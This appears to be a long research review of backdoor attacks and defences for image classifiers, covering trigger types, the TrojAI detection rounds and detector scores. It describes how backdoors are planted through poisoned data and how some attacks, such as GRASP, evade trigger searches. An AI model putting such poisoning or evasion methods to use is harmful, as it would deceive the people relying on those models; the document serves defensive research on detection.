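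Abad and colleagues add that "only one case involved a dynamically generated trigger", one that changes from image to image. They are probably referring to the top five attacks, because individual papers use such triggers fairly often. *BAN* (2024), which shares four authors with the review, tested an attack that generates a pattern for each image. So did *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*.

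Only nine of the 183 papers report how stealthy the attacks were. More may have used stealthy attacks, since a researcher can test a defence on WaNet's slight warp without measuring how visible the warp is. Stealth also has several meanings. Abad and colleagues describe WaNet as hard to see in the image but conspicuous in the network's internal features, whereas an adaptive version of Blended is visible in the image but well hidden in the features.

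### What researchers tested besides BadNets

Seven defence papers from 2022 to 2025 suggest which attacks are usually tested, although they are not a random sample. All seven used both BadNets and Blended, and only *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) used nothing else. *BAN* tested seven attacks, including one that warps the image and one that works on only one source class. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* and *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) each tested six, and *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) tested nine. *PSBD* (2024) included an attack that hides different noise in every image. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (2025) used two patch attacks, three attacks that change the whole image, and three whose triggers are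 sunglasses, tattoos and masks on faces.

Nearly all of these papers test on a patch, usually as one of several tests. If the 183 papers are similar, it is accurate to say that "most evaluations use patches", but misleading if that suggests they use little else.

Attack names are a poor guide to the type of trigger, so even a full list of them would not show how many triggers were patches. *PSBD* describes the trigger of the TrojanNN attack as "generated", while *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* classes the same attack as a patch. The input-aware attack counts as dynamic, but Dunnett and colleagues describe its triggers as local patterns similar to those of BadNets, with a different pattern, position and size for each image. A count of BadNets alone would miss both attacks. The name "Blended" is also ambiguous. In *BAN* the blended trigger is random noise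 at 20% opacity, while *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* treats BadNets as a Blended attack at full opacity, so that the name describes the trigger's opacity and not its size.

Images are the most common domain among the 183 papers, but the sample also includes defences for large language models, networks that process graphs, and malware classifiers, where an image patch would make no sense. The relevant figure is the share of image papers that used only patches. Abad and colleagues don't report it, but it should be possible to calculate it from their spreadsheet.

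### Why researchers kept using patches

Researchers criticised the choice of attacks well before this review. *TrojanZoo* (2020), which introduced an earlier platform for testing attacks against defences, objected that most studies used "a fairly limited set of attacks/defenses". Nobody knew, for instance, whether STRIP worked against a newer attack called ABE. *TrojanZoo* also objected that studies used inconsistent settings, so their conclusions were not comparable.

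More varied attacks would make each evaluation more complete, but defences are easier to compare when they are tested on at least some of the same attacks. BadNets is the obvious candidate because nearly everyone already has results for it. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* calls it "the most representative and classic backdoor attack" and takes its implementations of attacks and defences from BackdoorBench. *PSBD* uses poisoned data supplied by BackdoorBench. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* follows an earlier defence paper even in its choice of target class. Reusing earlier setups makes new results easier to compare with old ones, but one research group's choice of test can then persist for years without anyone reconsidering whether it is a good one.

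Patches are also easy to implement. Stamping a white square takes a few lines of code, whereas a sample-specific attack may require the researcher to train another network to produce the triggers. Each extra attack also adds to an already large amount of computing. If a researcher compares a new defence with six rivals on three datasets, one more attack means three more backdoored networks or poisoned training sets and 21 more runs of a defence, even with a single architecture and poisoning rate. Abad and colleagues' own comparison of about 15 defences took more than 170 days of computing time with only five attacks.

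A patch also reliably produces a working backdoor. In Abad and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, BadNets had an ASR of at least 97% on every architecture before any defence, while WaNet never reached 50%. If a detector misses a backdoor that works almost every time, the detector is clearly at fault, but if the backdoor works only half the time, it is hard to know whether the detector is weak or the training failed to plant much of a backdoor.

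Another advantage of a patch is its known location, which a warp or colour filter lacks. A researcher testing trigger inversion can compare the position and size of the recovered mask with those of the real one, as Wang and colleagues did for Neural Cleanse. This comparison is more useful for understanding a detector than for scoring it, though, since Neural Cleanse correctly flagged two face-recognition networks after recovering patterns in the wrong place.

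The most common argument for patches is that an attacker can use one in the physical world. Someone can put a sticker on a stop sign, as Gu and colleagues did, and a camera will record it. An attacker would usually need access to the image after the camera has taken it to apply a warp or a faint overlay. A patch trigger is therefore the more realistic threat to a car or a security camera.

This argument is weaker for the patches that researchers actually use. BackdoorBench's default white square is identical in every image, whereas a real sticker varies in size, angle and brightness between photographs. Sunglasses and tattoos are also physical triggers, and they attract less suspicion than a white square. Abad and colleagues also mention attackers who put stickers on real signs in the hope that the photographs will end up in a training set. These attackers would not normally control the labels,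 and a person labelling the photographs would still call a stickered stop sign a stop sign. This would therefore be a clean-label attack, and Turner and colleagues found that plain stamping works badly for those.

Evaluations should still include patches, because a simple test can expose a bad defence. Abad and colleagues found that one defence, which clusters the training data, left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. They warn against assuming that a defence that works in hard cases will also work in easy ones, and recommend testing both.

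### The case against relying on them

The main objection is that many defences, such as Neural Cleanse, assume the same kind of trigger that the test uses. A good score is then little evidence of how they perform against other triggers, which attackers have an obvious reason to choose. Dunnett and colleagues report that because defences succeeded at identifying the fixed triggers of BadNets, the designers of later attacks came to prefer triggers that vary between images. A defence tested only on BadNets is therefore tested only against attacks that predate any attempt to evade it.

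Dunnett and colleagues also found that many removal methods were evaluated on a limited range of attacks, datasets and architectures. These limits can compound. A fixed patch on small photographs, with a high poisoning rate and a standard network, is easier to deal with than any one of those choices would suggest.

A familiar type of trigger is not necessarily easy to detect. The organisers of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge say in their *FAQ* that they based their attacks on BadNets and Blended because both were well known, then modified them "to be harder to detect". A survey that recorded only the attack's name would put such a backdoor in the same category as one triggered by an unmodified white square.

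A count of papers also shows only what researchers tested, not how well their defences worked. Suppose two research groups each test a detector only on BadNets and report an AUROC of 98%. One detector looks for small patterns and would drop to 55% on colour filters. The other looks for a feature common to all backdoors and would stay at 95%. The two papers would have identical entries in the spreadsheet. When a defence has only been tested narrowly, its performance on other triggers is unknown and may be good.

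Conversely, a paper that tests nine attacks gets credit for variety even if its defence fails on three of them or its designers tuned it on all nine. Almost all the papers in the sample come from leading conferences, so the sample may also differ from the rest of the literature. Reviewers there may demand more attacks than reviewers elsewhere, in which case the typical published defence was tested even more narrowly than the typical one in the sample.

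Abad and colleagues' claim that these habits create false confidence therefore depends more on their experiments than on their count. To show that patches made detection look easier, researchers have to run the same detector on comparable models with different triggers and measure the difference.

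## The triggers built into TrojAI's image models

Measuring how much a detector depends on patches requires many comparable models with different triggers, which few research groups can afford to train. IARPA paid for such a collection through TrojAI, whose test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, and recorded the trigger in each image model. The first image round used only patch triggers. From the second round on, some models had colour filters instead. Most later changes affected when a trigger works rather than what kind it is.

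### A finished model and a sealed test

IARPA presented TrojAI to researchers in February 2019, invited proposals that May and started the work in 2020. *TrojAI*, IARPA's public description of the programme, deals with an organisation that is about to use a finished AI system and wants to know whether it contains a backdoor. The organisation may have no access to the training data, because someone else may have built the system. Reese and colleagues explain that the programme therefore focused on inspecting trained models and mostly did not search for poisoned data. In 2022, IARPA extended TrojAI to more kinds of AI and to repairing backdoored models.

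IARPA describes the ideal trigger as something the attacker can control where the AI operates. It must also be rare there, because a model that often misbehaved would make its users suspicious. In the agency's example, a classifier separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, and an attacker trains it to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, uses the example of stop signs with yellow squares, as Gu and colleagues did. Both triggers are small objects that a person could attach to something in the scene.

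ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the teams that IARPA paid to build detectors, and other researchers could also enter. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. For each detection round on images, it published a set of training models, labelled as clean or backdoored, and kept the test models secret. Entrants submitted their detector as a container, a single file that holds a program and the software it needs. NIST ran the container on the secret models in a virtual machine with no network connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues write that releasing the test models would have let researchers examine them by hand, whereas the programme's goal was automatic detection.

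NIST also limited computing time. Submissions had ten minutes per model in August 2020 (24 hours for 144 test models) and seven and a half minutes in the next round (36 hours for 288 models). By September 2022 the limit was 15 minutes per model. These limits rule out some of the more thorough searches, such as the full version of *DISTIL*, which needed hours per model.

NIST drew the test models from the same distribution as the published ones, so entrants knew which kinds of trigger to expect and roughly how common each was. Someone buying a model from a dishonest supplier would not have this information. The shared distribution favours weight analysis and other methods that learn from labelled examples. It also lets designers of trigger-inversion methods add a separate search for each expected type of trigger, like the filter search in ABS.

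Five rounds tested backdoor detection in image classifiers. Their numbering skips from 4 to 11 because rounds on text and object detection came in between. The table uses Reese and colleagues' model counts.

| Dataset | Training / test / holdout models | Architectures | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 (Round 1) | 1,000 / 100 / 100 | 3 | Single-colour polygons |
| August 2020 (Round 2) | 1,104 / 144 / 144 | More than 20 | Instagram filters; triggers that work on one, two or all classes |
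| December 2020 (Round 3) | 1,008 / 288 / 288 | As in August | Adversarial training |
| February 2021 (Round 4) | 1,007 / 288 / 288 | Several | Up to two triggers per model, with conditions |
| September 2022 (Round 11) | 288 / 216 / 216 | 3 | Up to four triggers per model and about 130 classes |

### Polygons only

NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the documentation for TrojAI's first round, lists a single type of trigger, a polygon of uniform colour with 3 to 12 sides, so the round used no whole-image triggers. NIST chose the colour at random and placed the polygon at a specific position on the surface of a traffic sign.

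NIST designed 600 artificial signs, and each model was trained to recognise five of them, pasted onto photographs of roads. The three architectures were ResNet50, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, all standard networks for photographs. Half the models had backdoors, and every model classified more than 99% of clean images correctly.

These polygons were more realistic than BackdoorBench's fixed white square. NIST varied the viewing angle and the sign's position against the background, and trained the models to handle rotations of up to 30 degrees and small changes of scale. A polygon attached to the sign would move and tilt with it. Their uniform colour was less realistic and gave detectors a simple pattern to recover.

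NIST deliberately varied the model architecture, the size of the polygon and the share of poisoned images. The polygon covered 6% or 20% of the sign, give or take four percentage points. Poisoned images made up 10% or 50% of the images in the target class, give or take five points. If the five classes were equally large, this would be about 2% or 10% of the whole training set. Gu and colleagues had used 10% for digits. None of the three factors showed a clear relationship with how hard a backdoor was to detect.

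NIST announced that a software bug had left a few of the round's models, including two in the test set, labelled as poisoned even though they contained no trigger. It told entrants not to use these models.

### Why NIST added filters

TrojAI added whole-image triggers in its second round. The backdoored models in NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* used either a polygon or one of five Instagram-style filters (Gotham, Nashville, Kelvin, Lomo and Toaster) as the trigger. NIST gives the size of the polygons as 2% to 25% of the image area. If this refers to the whole 224×224-pixel input image, a polygon replaced between about 1,000 and 12,500 pixels, while a filter changed all 50,176.

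Many detectors look for a compact patch with a drastic effect on the output. Reese and colleagues write that filter triggers "challenge the localization assumption" of these methods. NIST made trigger type one of three factors in the experiment so that it could measure how much switching from polygons to filters affected detection.

A filter is a less plausible trigger for attacking a road-sign classifier than a polygon, which is much closer to IARPA's description of a trigger that the attacker controls in the operating environment. The filters are therefore more useful for testing whether a detector depends on patches than for imitating the most likely attack on a car.

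The other two factors were the number of classes in the model, from 5 to 25, and the number of classes on which the trigger worked, which was one, two or all. NIST's documentation doesn't give the proportions, but a planned experiment would normally divide the models about equally between the levels of each factor. About half of the roughly 696 backdoored models in the round, or 348, would then have a polygon trigger, and the rest a filter. A third of the polygons would work on every class, so about 116 models, or one in six, would have the all-to-one patch backdoor that Wang and colleagues designed Neural Cleanse for. NIST recorded the factors for every model in a public file, so anyone could replace these estimates with exact counts.

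Some of the polygons may also have been too large for Neural Cleanse. TrojAI's polygons could cover up to 25% of the image, while the method's limit was about 19% on German traffic signs. The comparison is rough because the images and models were different.

The second round also used more varied models, with more than 20 architectures ranging from small networks for phones to large ones such as ResNet-152. The sign filled between 20% and 80% of the background, some images had rain or fog, and the poisoned share of the target class ranged from 1% to 50%. This variation makes it harder to isolate the trigger's effect using a few dozen models, but it also makes a difference between polygons and filters less likely to come from one unusual architecture.

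### False alarms and adversarial training

The third round opened in October 2020 with the same trigger design. Kulp-McDowall (2020) wrote in *Round 3 is Now Live!* that the organisers were moving on because of the progress so far and "concerns over false positives" in the second round's data.

Clean models can have accidental weaknesses that look like planted backdoors, which is one cause of false positives. An adversarial example, an input altered after training to make the model fail, can exploit these weaknesses. Models that make many ordinary mistakes cause similar confusion, so NIST also required high accuracy.

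NIST tried to reduce the accidental weaknesses through adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images with their correct labels. NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* describes two ways to alter the images. Projected gradient descent changes an image over 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, each chosen to increase the network's error. The quicker method, *Fast is Better than Free*, takes a single larger step. NIST altered the images in 10% or 30% of the batches and limited the total change to any pixel to 4, 8 or 16 of the 255 brightness levels. With a limit of 8 and four steps, for example, each step changed a pixel by up to 4 levels.

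A limit of 16 levels allows a faint change to the whole image but not an opaque polygon. Adversarial training therefore prepared the models for faint changes, but it may have done less to prepare them for the small opaque patterns that Neural Cleanse and K-Arm look for. Reese and colleagues report that false positives remained a major problem throughout the programme and that teams had to design methods to filter them out.

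### Triggers with conditions

The fourth round opened on 17 December 2020. *Round4 Is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2020) promised "subtler triggers" and announced that a model could now have several triggers, each working only under certain conditions. Reese and colleagues mention two possible triggers per model. NIST kept the adversarial training. Its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023) lists 1,008 training models, one more than the final report. The round probably had both polygon and filter triggers, since NIST describes the September 2022 set, which had both, as an expansion of the fourth round's ideas.

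A model with several triggers can have unrelated backdoors. In an example from the final report, one trigger makes the model classify images of class 2 as class 3, while another makes it classify class 5 as class 1. Two triggers can also apply to the same source class, so that a red polygon changes the model's label for class 2 images to class 3 and a blue one changes it to class 4. NIST had to choose triggers that looked different enough for the network to tell them apart.

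The conditions could concern class, position or colour. A trigger with a position condition might work only in the bottom left of the sign. A trigger with a colour condition might be a red polygon that stops working if painted green. Filters can have a colour condition too, meaning that the wrong filter has no effect. Only polygons can have position conditions, because a filter covers the whole picture.

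Position and colour conditions make a backdoor less likely to be discovered by accident, but they don't always make it harder to search for. Trigger inversion optimises both the mask and the pattern, so it can in principle find the right position and colour together. Class conditions, however, multiply the number of searches needed.

The accuracy requirements may also have removed some of the subtler backdoors from the data. NIST left out 1,835 models from the fourth round, more than the 1,583 it included, and 867 from the third. Some were spares, and others had failed the accuracy criteria. If some of the failed models had learned their triggers badly, the backdoors in the final set were clearer than those in a random sample of attempts.

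In September 2022, after more than a year of rounds on other subjects, NIST ran one more detection round on image classifiers. Majurski (2022), in *image-classification-sep2022 (Round11) is Live on the Leaderboard*, said the round was meant to measure progress since the fourth round. The new models used two convolutional architectures, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into tiles and relates them to one another. NIST's *image-classification-sep2022* lists two trigger types, polygons and filters, with zero, one, two or four triggers in each model. It also adds texture as a condition, so the right shape with the wrong texture has no effect.

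TrojAI's organizers raised the number of classes to about 130 in the hope that the models would use more of their capacity. The increase also made searching much slower. A model with 130 classes has 16,770 pairs of different source and target classes, so a detector that divided its 15 minutes equally would have about a twentieth of a second for each pair. Methods such as K-Arm, which quickly abandon unpromising pairs, are much better suited to this than a full search.

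A change in how NIST trained the models may also have made detection easier, especially by weight analysis. It trained the early models from scratch, each from its own random starting weights. Reese and colleagues write that later in the programme it added backdoors to models that were already trained, and that the weights then changed little. A detector could therefore look for small departures from a familiar starting point. Because both the triggers and the training method changed, differences in scores between early and late rounds can't be put down to triggers alone.

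### Polygons that do nothing

To train a class-conditional backdoor, NIST also stamped the trigger on images it should not affect. Suppose a red triangle should make a model classify images of class 2 as class 3. If only images of class 2 carry the triangle, all with the false label 3, the network can learn the simpler rule that a triangle means class 3, and the backdoor would then work on other classes too. NIST prevented this by stamping images of other classes and leaving their labels correct. If these make up half the stamped images, the simpler rule fails on about half of all stamped images, so the network has to recognise both the triangle and class 2.

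This makes detection harder for standard Neural Cleanse, because the real trigger does not send every class to the target. The extra images should also reduce the range of patterns that work as the trigger. Neural Cleanse succeeded on two face-recognition models by finding a pattern different from the real trigger, and detectors should succeed that way less often here.

NIST calls these ineffective stamps "spurious triggers". In September 2022, it greatly increased their number and put them in the training images of clean models too. A clean model trained this way is shown the polygon many times and learns to give the same answer with or without it. A detector therefore has to determine whether the polygon changes the model's answer, not just whether the model was trained on images containing polygons.

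### Textured patches for object detectors

NIST also built two sets of models for object detection, the task of drawing a box around each object in a picture and naming it. The August 2022 set had 432 models and the February 2023 set had 486. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* record for the later set, the training images included artificial street scenes and aerial photographs from the DOTA_v2 collection.

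The triggers in these models could remove a bounding box, add a false one, move one or change its label. In one of Reese and colleagues' examples, a patch on a zebra makes the model miss that animal but not the others in the picture. In another, the trigger lies on a roundabout, where people might mistake it for public art. Some patches affected every object of a class across the picture, which Reese and colleagues call "global effect" triggers. These were still patches, so unlike the earlier filter triggers, they did not test the assumption that a trigger is a patch.

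NIST gave the polygons textures to make them harder to recover and remove. To recover a single-colour polygon, a detector has to find its shape, its position and three colour values. Each pixel of a textured polygon can have its own colour, so a polygon of 1,000 pixels can have up to 3,000 colour values, although a detector may only need to approximate the texture. The type of trigger is the same, so a method that assumes a small mask is still suitable.

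### How much of TrojAI was patches

Of TrojAI's 19,264 models, 6,790 (about 35%) classify images, including 311 from a 2024 round on repairing backdoors. Another 6,882 perform older text tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. The rest are large language models and models for cybersecurity, object detection and game-like environments.

Image classifiers, and therefore patches, made up a smaller share of the sealed test sets NIST used to rank detectors than of the public training data researchers could download. The early image rounds had about 1,000 training models each but only 100 to 288 test models. In total, image classifiers make up 1,060 of the 5,466 test models, or 19%.

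Only some of TrojAI's image models had polygon triggers. The June 2020 round had about 600 such models. If the next two rounds were divided equally between polygons and filters, they had another 744. The total would then be about 1,344 of the 2,088 backdoored models in the first three rounds, or 64%. The later image rounds are harder to count because one model could have several triggers. Even if every backdoored image classifier in the programme had a polygon, there would be about 3,400, or 18% of all TrojAI models. Including the object detectors with polygons would raise this to about 20%.

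Counting only image patches understates how common small local triggers were. The triggers in the text rounds were inserted words and phrases, which Reese and colleagues compare to polygons. None was the text equivalent of a filter. Triggers in other domains varied more. In one game-like environment, for example, the trigger rescaled and shifted all the numbers that the model received as input.

The whole-image triggers were also much less varied than the attacks in the research literature. NIST's documentation lists five filters, all colour effects applied in the same way to every poisoned image. The image rounds had no blended pictures, warps or noise that varied from image to image, although researchers had published attacks of all these kinds by the September 2022 round. TrojAI can therefore show whether a detector works on triggers other than patches, but success on its filters is weak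 evidence that the detector would also find a warp.

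## What detectors achieved in the TrojAI image rounds

At least one team met TrojAI's target in every image-classification round, whether the models had only patch triggers or colour filters as well. In the September 2022 round, detectors were better at finding filters than polygons, so easy patches cannot explain the high scores. The scores depended much more on the example models that NIST supplied. Detectors often did badly on models from other rounds, even when the trigger types were the same.

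### The target

A TrojAI detector gives each model a probability $p$ that it is backdoored. In the early rounds, NIST scored these probabilities by their average cross-entropy over the $N$ test models:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if model $i$ is backdoored and 0 if it is clean. Each model contributes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the detector assigned to the right answer, so a lower score is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores ln 2, or 0.693. The target was half of that, 0.3466. A detector would reach it by assigning the right answer a probability of 0.71 every time. Reese and colleagues give the two values as 0.690 and 0.345.

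A detector that is equally confident in all its verdicts has to be right about 89% of the time to reach the target, and its confidence has to match its accuracy. Suppose two detectors each classify 90 of 100 models correctly. One that gives every verdict a probability of 90% scores 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 and beats the target, while one that gives every verdict 99% scores 0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 4.605 = 0.470 and fails.

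Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to keep them away from 0 and 1. The programme eventually made AUROC its main measure, because AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the models. A detector can do well on AUROC and badly on cross-entropy. One entry from Indiana University in the second round had an AUROC of 71%, well above chance, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times what guessing would give.

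### Scores by round

The table gives the best cross-entropy in each of the first four rounds, along with the AUROCs that Reese and colleagues report for trigger inversion by teams at Purdue University and SRI International.

| Round | Best cross-entropy | Purdue's AUROC | SRI's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 (polygons only) | 0.303 | 91% | – |
| August 2020 (filters added) | 0.324 | 91% | 88% |
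| December 2020 (adversarial training added) | 0.300 | 92% | 91% |
| February 2021 (conditional triggers added) | 0.322 | 90% | 93% |

Scores did not fall as NIST added filters and conditions. The small differences between them mean little, because an AUROC measured on 100 to 288 test models can easily move three points by chance.

The rounds may have differed in difficulty even though the best scores in the table all lie a little below the target of 0.345. Teams redesigned their detectors for each round, with about 1,000 new example models to learn from. Reese and colleagues also noticed that once a team had met the target in a round, it tended to try more experimental techniques, which did worse. The best scores therefore probably reflect when teams stopped trying to improve them as well as how good their methods were.

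Combining detectors from several teams gave better results. When Reese and colleagues trained a classifier on the outputs of each team's best entry, cross-entropy fell from 0.300 to 0.204 in the third round and from 0.322 to 0.228 in the fourth, though it rose slightly in the second. In a separate experiment on the third round, they combined 17 detectors from three teams and reached 0.148 on models the combining classifier had not seen. Combining only five of the 17 worked almost as well (0.149). The teams' detectors must have made different mistakes, and a single detector's score understates what was possible with the same models.

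More teams did well in the September 2022 round than in the fourth round. Reese and colleagues counted 14 entries from two teams in the fourth round with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an AUROC of at least 85%, and 96 from six teams in the later one. The strongest of the six teams averaged an AUROC of 95.9% and a cross-entropy of 0.260 over 19 entries. NIST closed the fourth round but left the later one open to new entries, which gave teams much longer to improve. SRI's trigger inversion, however, did worse than before, with an AUROC of 86%.

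### Old detectors on new models

Reese and colleagues tested how specialised the detectors were by running entries from the second, third and fourth rounds on the models from all three. Most did well only on the round they were built for. Purdue's second-round entries worked a little on the third round and poorly on the fourth. Entries from a team led by ARM did well on the third round but poorly on the other two.

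New kinds of trigger cannot fully explain the poor transfer between rounds. The second and third rounds had the same trigger design, and the main change between them was adversarial training, yet detectors still transferred badly. SRI's fourth-round entries also did poorly on these two earlier rounds, whose simpler triggers should have been easy for a detector that had learned to handle harder ones.

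Some of the loss may have come from poor calibration. Reese and colleagues compared the detectors by cross-entropy, so a detector could score poorly even if it still ranked unfamiliar models correctly, because its probabilities were poorly calibrated. AUROCs for the same runs would distinguish poor calibration from poor ranking.

Purdue's detectors became more general over time. Some of its fourth-round entries did well on the second round and reasonably on the third. SRI's TopoTrigger, which was tested on the first and fourth rounds, relied more on labelled examples. It recovers many possible patches from a model, favouring those that form one connected piece. It then passes their shape, colour and effect on the model's output to a neural network, which classifies the model as clean or backdoored. The network learns from labelled models, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold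 increase in their number. Such a detector could easily learn patterns in one round's models that do not hold in the next.

Repeated submission does not seem to have inflated the leaderboard scores. Entrants could submit about twice a day, so they might also have overfitted to the secret test set by tuning their detectors through trial and error. To check, Reese and colleagues used a holdout set, a further set of secret models whose scores entrants could not use for tuning. In the fourth round, none of the detectors did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, though they often did better on the public training models than on either. Three early Purdue entries, for example, did very well on the training models and poorly on both secret sets. The next entry did worse on the training models but better on the secret ones, and beat the target.

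The public scores are therefore a fair measure of performance on new models from the same round, but a buyer should expect worse results on models from anywhere else. Reese and colleagues also report that adapting a method from images to another kind of data took the teams a lot of extra work. In later rounds, NIST released fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to encourage more general detectors.

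### Filters and polygons

The clearest comparison of trigger types comes from September 2022. Reese and colleagues checked which recorded properties of a model made the 96 good entries more or less likely to classify it correctly. Accuracy dropped by more than 20% on backdoored models without any filter triggers. Polygons were harder to detect than filters, and filters were harder to detect when NIST had confined them to one part of the image.

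Researchers had expected the opposite. In 2021, *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* argued that earlier detectors generally could not handle filters because they needed to know a lot about the trigger in advance. Its own method needs no such information. It adds up the last-layer weights feeding each class and uses Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for outliers, to check whether one class's total is abnormally large. A trigger that sends all images to one class, whether it is a polygon or a filter, forces that class to accept a wider range of features than the others. The paper plots the outlier scores for polygon and filter models separately, and claims to be the first to detect the filter models with such high accuracy. Filters were thus a bigger problem for methods that search for a small pattern than for methods that do not.

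TrojAI also used only five filters, a weakness that a real attacker could avoid. A detector with some clean images could apply each filter and check whether the model's answers changed, without having to search for the trigger. Polygons can have countless combinations of shape, colour, texture and position. Reese and colleagues report that teams could usually detect filters with surrogate models, which stand in for the model under test, and kept trigger inversion mainly for polygons. A newly designed filter might have removed the teams' advantage. The result shows that filters from a short, familiar list were easier to detect than polygons, but extending it to whole-image triggers in general would be risky.

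Other differences between the models are less likely to explain the gap. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that an attacker can make either a polygon or a filter work on every class or only on some, so a fair comparison has to account for this. In September 2022, the number of triggers and how NIST configured them each changed detection accuracy by no more than 2%.

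The size of the gap between models with and without filters is less certain than the margins of error in the analysis suggest. Reese and colleagues report that one Indiana team's 16 entries classified 95.05% of ResNet50 models correctly, plus or minus 1.25 points. That margin would be right for 1,152 independent results (16 entries on 72 models each), but these results were not independent, because one team submitted all the entries and tested them on the same models. With only 72 independent results, the margin would be about five points. The difference of more than 20% is still probably real, since the round had 108 backdoored test models, but it could be considerably smaller or larger.

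A similar analysis of the fourth round does not list trigger type among the properties that mattered. Its other findings are hard to rely on. Backdoored models with lower accuracy were harder to detect in the fourth round, but in September 2022 those with higher accuracy were harder to detect. Reese and colleagues warn that they could analyse only about 300 of the about 900 million models that the fourth round's settings allowed.

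### What should make a backdoor detectable

Researchers at Indiana University approached the question mathematically. They compared the images and labels that an honest model learns from with those that a backdoored model learns from. The more the two distributions differ, they argued, the easier the backdoor should be to detect. They measured the difference by the total variation distance $d$, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common, and proved that

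$$\Big(\frac{\beta}{Z}-\frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\Big)\Pr(B)\;\le\; d\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(B)$$

Here $\Pr(B)$ is the share of ordinary images on which the trigger would work if someone added it. The attacker supplies $\beta$ triggered images for every such ordinary image. In normal data, the ordinary images are $\kappa$ times as common as their triggered versions. $\Delta$ measures how much the backdoored model's outputs on triggered images differ from those of a model without the backdoor, and $Z$ normalizes the probabilities to sum to 1. The result holds when $\kappa\beta$ is at least 1.

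If a trigger never appears in normal data, $\kappa$ is infinite and the two bounds become equal. The distance is then the share of triggered images in the attacker's data. Suppose a model has ten equally common classes and the attacker adds one triggered image for every ten eligible ones. If the trigger works on the nine classes other than the target, the attacker adds nine triggered images per 100 clean ones, and the distance is 9/109, or 8.3%. If it works on only one class, the distance is 1/101, or 1.0%. A class-conditional trigger should therefore be harder to detect, whether it is a patch or a filter.

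A filter trigger that looks like a normal change in lighting has a lower $\kappa$, because similar images occur in normal data. This lowers the minimum distance and may make the backdoor harder to find. A trigger that still works when slightly altered has a larger $\Pr(B)$, which should make it easier to find. The Indiana team also studied why trigger searches succeed, and found that a backdoored model's output often changes slowly near a triggered input, so a search can approach the trigger in small steps. Their attack, GRASP, makes the output change faster, and they report that it evades such searches without weakening the backdoor.

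Filter triggers were easier to detect in September 2022, which the theory does not predict. The theory accounts for how much a backdoor changes the data, but not for what the defender already knows, such as a list of five filters.

One of its predictions is that more triggered images should make the distance larger and detection easier. Reese and colleagues checked this in the fourth round, but they contradict themselves about the result. In the text, they write that detection became harder as the trigger appeared more often in the training data, but in their list of conclusions they name lower trigger fractions as the difficult case. They report more clearly that models with two triggers were easier to detect than models with one, presumably because a detector only had to find one of the two triggers.

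### Fine-tuned models and weight analysis

In September 2022, a weight-analysis method described by Reese and colleagues reached an AUROC of 99%, compared with 96% for the best other method. It puts all of a model's weights into one list, subtracts the weights of a reference model and trains a linear classifier on the result. The high score may reflect how NIST made the models more than how visible backdoors are in general.

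Reese and colleagues say that detection was much easier when NIST had fine-tuned many models from the same pre-trained one, because a backdoor then appears as a small, regular difference from the original. Their accounts differ on how often NIST built image models this way. In one, they say that NIST trained models from scratch whenever possible, and that the object-detection rounds were among the first to use pre-trained models. In another, they say that TrojAI models were typically pre-trained, and they list the September 2022 classifiers among them.

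The linear classifier's results suggest that those image classifiers started from the same weights. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so in two networks trained from different random weights, the weight at a given position in the list usually has a different role. A classifier that compares weights position by position should struggle on such networks. On networks that the organisers of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge had trained from random weights, the linear classifier's AUROC was 54% for digits and 44% for traffic signs, about the same as guessing, although it reached 100% on one set of photographs. On the September 2022 models, it scored between 96% and 100% on all three architectures, so positions in those models evidently corresponded.

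Sorting each group of weights by size before comparing them removes information about position. This raised the scores on the digit and traffic-sign networks to 87% and 90%. On the September 2022 models, it lowered the score for ResNet50 from 100% to 80%, which again suggests that position was useful there. In another table from the same work, the sorted version scores 99% on the whole round, so the size of the loss is unclear.

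A shared starting point is realistic in some cases. Reese and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a popular model, adds a backdoor and uploads it again under a similar name. A defender who recognises the original could compare the two. A supplier's private model may have no original to compare with, and in that case a score of 99% in this round is a poor guide to how well a detector would work.

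The advantage applies to both polygons and filters, so it does not explain why filters were easier, but it does make the later scores a poor measure of progress. Between the fourth round and September 2022, SRI's AUROC for trigger inversion fell from 93% to 86%, while weight analysis produced some of the best results. Reese and colleagues note that inversion works better on models trained from scratch, but the newer round also had many more classes to search.

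### Patches in object detectors

The two object-detection rounds show that patches can be difficult for some detectors to find even when they are the only triggers. In August 2022, both the linear weight classifier and Purdue's trigger inversion had an AUROC of 96%. In February 2023, inversion still reached 93%, but the linear classifier fell to 52%. A different form of weight analysis reached 75%. The August models came from one dataset and two architectures, while the later ones were much more varied, so the examples were less useful for training a classifier.

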